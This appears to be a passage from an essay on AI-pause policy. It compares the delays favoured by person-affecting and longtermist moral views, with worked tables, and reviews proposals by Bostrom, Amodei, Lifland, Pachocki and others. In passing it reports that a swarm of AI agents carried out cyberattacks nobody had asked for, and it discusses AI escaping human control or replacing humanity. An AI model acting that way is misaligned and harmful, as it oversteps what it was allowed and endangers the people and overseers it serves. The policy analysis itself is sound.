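| Initial risk | Yearly safety progress | Yearly background risk | Person-affecting view (years) | Longtermist view (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.7 | 29.0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% | 9.4 | 37.7 |
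| 50% | 10% | 2% | 11.3 (with 3% discounting) | 10.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.1% | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Raising the initial risk from 20% to 50% makes a delay of about ten years attractive to people who care only about the living. But it adds 8.7 years to the date each view favors, so the views remain just as far apart. This counts against the argument that a more pessimistic estimate of the danger should settle the dispute.

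In the third row the dates nearly meet, at 10.8 years for the longtermist view and 11.3 for the person-affecting view. The two sides have almost nothing to negotiate about the length of the delay, since moving from 10.8 to 11.3 years would reduce the chance of a surviving future by only about 0.02 percentage points. But if new research brought the background risk back down to 0.1%, the longtermist date would rise to 37.7 years while the other stayed the same. The two sides would have no rule for dealing with this unless they had already agreed on one, so they would benefit from choosing a rule, and deciding who can revise the estimates, while they still roughly agree on the length of the delay.

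The third row also has a problem. A 2% yearly chance of extinction from other causes would threaten people alive today too, raising their yearly death rate from 2.5% to 4.5%. The person-affecting date would then fall from 11.3 years to under seven. The dates match only if the catastrophes longtermists fear are ones most people would survive, such as a permanent dictatorship.

Fast safety progress is a more robust way for the two views to converge because it needs no unusual moral assumptions. When safety work removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, their preferred launch dates are less than 17 months apart. Each living person would lose about 31 expected life-years, or 2.3%, by waiting for the later date, while launching on the earlier one would lower the chance of a surviving future by 0.9 percentage points. Most people would call that a small disagreement, but a longtermist who counts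 10^16 future lives equally with present ones would still not accept an earlier date, because 0.9 points then amounts to about 86 trillion lives.

### How much should possible people count?

Bostrom suggests that the person-affecting stance may be one caucus in a moral parliament. If so, the short delays in his paper are what that caucus would propose before negotiating with the others, and they aren't evidence for or against an intermediate date. He compares the paper with those he wrote in 2001, 2003 and 2013 from the impersonal standpoint, which he thinks is even further from how governments make decisions.

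Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, would give the other caucus much less influence. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, he objected that if each of more than 10^23 possible future people has significant moral weight, the billions now alive count for almost nothing. He called this stance ghastly and said he would reject it even if he thought AI were riskier. He acknowledged that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

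Longtermists can reply that they haven't reduced anybody's weight. A person doesn't matter less because there are eight billion others, although her share of the total is tiny. That answers the claim about the worth of individuals, but not Barnett's main complaint that the interests of everyone alive could never affect the decision. Someone can share this complaint and still give possible people some weight. A view that counts them only up to some limit can favour a delay of about ten years by its own reasoning, though its supporters have to justify the limit.

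In an earlier essay for the effective altruism community, Barnett challenged the longtermist case for delay on its own terms. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would end every prospect of future value, but an AI takeover might not, because the AI systems could build a civilisation of their own. If their lives mattered as much as human ones, a strict utilitarian should mourn the people killed but would not regard the whole future as lost. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species that its supporters rarely state. He thinks people alive today have their own reasons to delay if the risk of extinction is very high, say above 50%, and to hurry if it is below about 15%.

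Barnett's argument fits into the formula for V(t). Suppose an AI civilisation that replaced humanity would be worth half as much as a human one. A failed launch would then lose only half of the future's value, the same effect as halving the initial risk. The longtermist's favoured delay in the worked example falls from 29 years to about 22. If the AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much, the delay is about seven years, and above roughly 95% the longtermist would launch at once.

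Nobody knows the right percentage. Critics of the essay replied that AI systems would probably not care about the things humans value, which would put the figure near zero. Barnett answered that the evidence is equally poor in both directions and that people should suspend judgment. But a government has to use some number. A longtermist who thought an AI civilisation equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one would use the average, one half, and still wait about 22 years.

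## What reasons have been given for the delays actually proposed?

People who want to slow AI down have proposed waits of 14 days, six months, a year or two, and ten years. None of them chose a length by weighing people alive now against later generations, which the government in the worked example has to do. Some based it on a rival's progress and others on the needs of safety research, and several of the numbers had no stated reason.

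### The six-month letter

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who run those companies, did not sign, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

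Hardly anybody seems to have wanted a six-month pause in particular. Later that year, a group of people who all considered AI dangerous debated a pause online, and the organisers couldn't find one person to argue for the letter's request. In Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it". He thought people had signed to show support for one of the positions it fell between. If he is right, six months was just the length that people with differing views were willing to put their names to.

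Alexander quotes David Manheim, a debater who favours regulation, as saying he had become convinced that the vast majority of the differences between those positions were about predictions, not values. People who expected safety research to go well opposed a pause, and Manheim thought most of the pessimists were open to evidence that a particular system was safe. So it would be a mistake to treat the six months as a bargain between people who care about the living and people who care about the far future.

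Critics who wanted a slower pace said the pause would be cosmetic, because companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway. Critics who wanted a faster pace said that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress would resume with a sudden jump, and that the most careful companies and countries would lose ground to the rest. Amodei argued in 2026 that nobody could have used the time well, because the models of 2023 were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers needed to study. He compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who work on AI and ethics, complained that the letter dwelt on hypothetical threats and ignored the ways people were already misusing AI.

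### As long as the lead lasts

Some of the debaters preferred what Alexander calls a surgical pause. It would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have advanced systems to experiment on, and it would last about as long as the leader's lead. In his example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the pause should last slightly under two years. A leading company could do this alone by using its lead to work on safety. But Alexander says that nobody may know when the danger is near or how long the lead is.

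A rival's progress limits the available delays, because anyone who waits longer than their lead lets the rival launch first. This limit is unrelated to what is at stake under either moral view. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news article, reports Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, whose lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months.

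The two views barely disagree when the lead is that short. In the worked example, the person-affecting view favours an eight-month delay. With a six-month lead, both views would favour using all of it. With a 12-month lead, they would disagree only about the last four months, and waiting through those would shorten each living person's expected life by about ten weeks. The launch would still carry a risk of about 18%. A longtermist would strongly object to that, but she would have no better date to propose unless the rival also agreed to wait.

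In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He argued that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capability levels, and they used the time for alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly. The word "even" suggests that he meant the figure as an example of a short delay that would still help, not as a target.

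Safety work is the reason given for the extra time, but competition with China limits how long the delay can last. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants a slowdown that doesn't sacrifice the American lead, and that he backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A delay of a year or two is longer than an American lead of six to 12 months, so the plan works only if China also slows down, willingly or not.

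Amodei describes Anthropic's approach as a middle way between depriving humanity of AI's benefits and building it recklessly. He mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which someone with a person-affecting view would see as a reason to hurry. But he doesn't use this to calculate how long a delay should be, or present the year or two as a compromise between moral views.

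If Amodei is right about the facts, he doesn't need a compromise between the person-affecting and longtermist views, because both would favour a longer delay than he asked for. At the worked example's 10% yearly safety progress, two years would cut a 20% risk only to 16.2%, which is not a great reduction. If safety work instead halved the remaining risk each year, two years would bring it down to 5%, but the person-affecting view would then favour waiting 2.6 years and the longtermist view about seven.

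The governments whose help he needed weren't interested. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump said no because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Other critics thought pacing was far from enough and wanted to stop the technology entirely.

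In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. His three reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumed he wouldn't. It's a good question, because only the first reason depends on the race. If Amodei would still refuse, then something other than China's progress also limits the delay he would accept, and he would have to explain how much weight he gives the benefits of an earlier launch against its risks.

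### Fourteen days, six weeks, 60 to 90 days

In the November essay, Amodei also calls for Congress to require a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The wait is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors in an accelerating loop, and to give people time to study each model before it helps make the next. In the passage that proposes 60 to 90 days, Amodei doesn't explain why he chose that length rather than, say, 30 days or 200.

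Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, which its CEO, Dario Amodei, called an experiment and a first small step. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety and security work hadn't progressed enough by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is evidence that Anthropic used the time, but the count is the company's own and doesn't show how much safer the next model will be.

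None of these numbers is how long a launch would be delayed, because other work continues during the wait. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians from wide distributions.

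If the longest of these effects carried over to launch, it would be delayed by five months. The person-affecting view favours eight months in the worked example, so both views would support a longer delay.

Häggström, who had earlier criticised Bostrom for arguing for speed, was scathing about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of models would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, which he considered a generous estimate. His figure is higher than Lifland's because he assumed all progress stops during each wait. He also objected that Amodei wouldn't adopt the longer period without guarantees that competitors would do the same. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world has a duty to delay it unconditionally.

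The other side complained about who would be in charge. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. Le Pogam also expected the leading companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Both objections would apply more strongly to a longer wait, but neither is an argument for a different number of days.

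### As long as safety work takes

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help. The American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he concludes that the slowdown has to be international. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. He doesn't set a length for the delay because he wants it to end when people know how to build such systems safely.

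OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed a condition instead of a date. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not to exceed them until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. He didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Altman endorsed the idea. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for an urgent pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, without saying how long the pause should last.

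A delay that lasts until a milestone is reached has no end if nobody can reach it. Matthew Barnett warned in the 2023 debate that the length of a pause might be hard to control once it had started, and pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that had become permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long wait. Nora Belrose, by contrast, argued in 2023 against any pause, because she expected one to push research into less careful countries and illegal labs and to slow safety work.

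One recent proposal does name a length. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", which two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Governments would register the training chips already in use and check that nobody was training with them. Fithian argues that cheating on a useful scale would be hard to hide. Training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and a few governments could control the supply of new ones.

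Holliday suggested a length of "maybe 10 years" but gave no reason for it. The details about chips explain how the United States and China could keep such an agreement, which each would join only if it could verify the other's compliance. They don't explain why it should last 10 years rather than five or 20. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. So far, neither government has agreed to slow AI through regulation.

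A pause on training would also hinder some safety research that could continue during a pause just before launch. Researchers could still study existing models, but much alignment work consists of training models differently, which would be hard on chips built to prevent training. If Bostrom is right that safety work goes fastest once the finished system exists, it would be better on both views to save some of the ten years for just before launch.

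### Delays chosen for the sake of the living

Bostrom does base the length of his proposed delay on a moral calculation, though only on the person-affecting view. He sums up his policy of hurrying to AGI and then pausing for months or a small number of years as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would keep the pause short partly because safety gains come early in his multiphase model, and partly because the pause itself may be dangerous. Systems just short of AGI could spread biological weapons or provoke a war, while any new medicines would take years to get through clinical trials. If the world's death rate changes suddenly at that stage, he thinks it is more likely to rise than to fall.

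In a 2025 online discussion, a commenter suggested a longer delay from a similar starting point. Another participant had claimed that anyone who cared only about the eight billion people now alive should probably rush towards AGI, since most of them would die of ageing within 50 years. The commenter replied that, on his own estimates of the danger, a delay of about ten years before building wildly superhuman AI probably made sense even from that moral perspective. People could meanwhile use AI systems about as capable as top human experts, or a little less so, under tight control, and these might reduce deaths. He didn't think the perspective would support the much longer pauses that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute discusses.

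The commenter was working out what one moral view recommends when the risk is high, not compromising between two views, and he didn't share that view's indifference to future people. The other participant objected to a related rule, that a year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point. Applied every year, the rule would accept a yearly risk of at least 1%, which would make humanity more likely than not to go extinct within a century. The commenter replied that the gamble needn't recur, because he didn't expect many similar trade-offs after the launch of superintelligence.

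Ten years looks far too long for the person-affecting view in the worked example partly because the model assumes that 2.5% of people die every year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the people alive. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people are young, so relatively few will die in the next decade. At a death rate of 0.76%, the launch threshold under the same stopping rule falls from a risk of 18.6% to about 6%, and the favoured delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. The death rate will rise as the population ages. At 1.1%, the favoured delay is about eight years.

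That narrows the gap between the two views from 28 years to about 20, and it makes the commenter's ten years quite reasonable for someone who counts only the living. This result depends on the assumption that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the figure were 1%, launching at once would be best even with the lower death rate.

Alexander gave a longtermist reason for a bounded delay but didn't say how long it should be. In 2023 he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a century without AI ends in extinction or severe social decline at more than 50%. He concluded that short, carefully tailored pauses could help a lot without adding much to the second risk. Spread evenly, 50% over a century is about 0.7% a year. With that background risk, the longtermist's preferred delay in the worked example falls from 29 years to about 11. But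 Alexander expects the dangers of going without AI to take a few generations to become critical, and some of them fall short of extinction, so his views would justify a delay longer than 11 years.

### The proposals and the four tests

The tests were designed for compromises between moral views, and none of these proposals was meant as one. Failing a test is therefore not a criticism of a proposal, but the results show whether the government could use the proposed length of delay as such a compromise. The table uses the numbers from the worked example except where noted.

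| Proposal | Source of the length | Do both views prefer it to no agreement? | Is nothing better for both? | Does the length respond to both views' losses? | Could people accept the rule in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter | What a coalition would sign, on Alexander's account | Doubtful, as it might change nothing | No, a later six months would be better | No | No rule |
| Pause for the length of the lead | A competitor's progress | Yes, if the lead is under about 16 months | Yes, if the rival won't wait | No | Yes |
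| Amodei's "extra year or two" | Safety work, limited by the American lead | Yes, if safety work is as fast as he implies | Only if no longer delay is possible | No | No rule |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | No reason given for the number | Yes | No, a few more months would be better | No | No rule |
| Hardwired ten-year pause | No reason given for the number | Yes at today's death rate, no at 2.5% | Probably not, as a pause nearer launch would be better | No | No rule |
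| Bostrom's short pause | A moral calculation, for the living only | Yes | Yes | Only to the losses of the living | No, it is one view's rule |
| The commenter's ten years | The same, with a pessimistic estimate of the danger | Yes, on his estimates | Probably | Only to the losses of the living | No, it is one view's rule |

The death rate matters enough to change the hardwired pause's result on the first test. If 8% of people died during a ten-year wait instead of the model's 22%, each living person could expect about 1,208 life-years, compared with 1,120 from a launch today.

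A pause that lasts as long as a country's lead holds up surprisingly well as a compromise, because two factions that didn't know the size of the lead could still agree to use all of it. But competitors would then determine the length of the pause. If Chinese developers caught up next spring, there would be no time left for a pause, although both factions would have just as much at stake.

Amodei's waiting period is the easiest to adjust because an agency could extend it as evidence came in. The officials Le Pogam distrusts would then decide its length.
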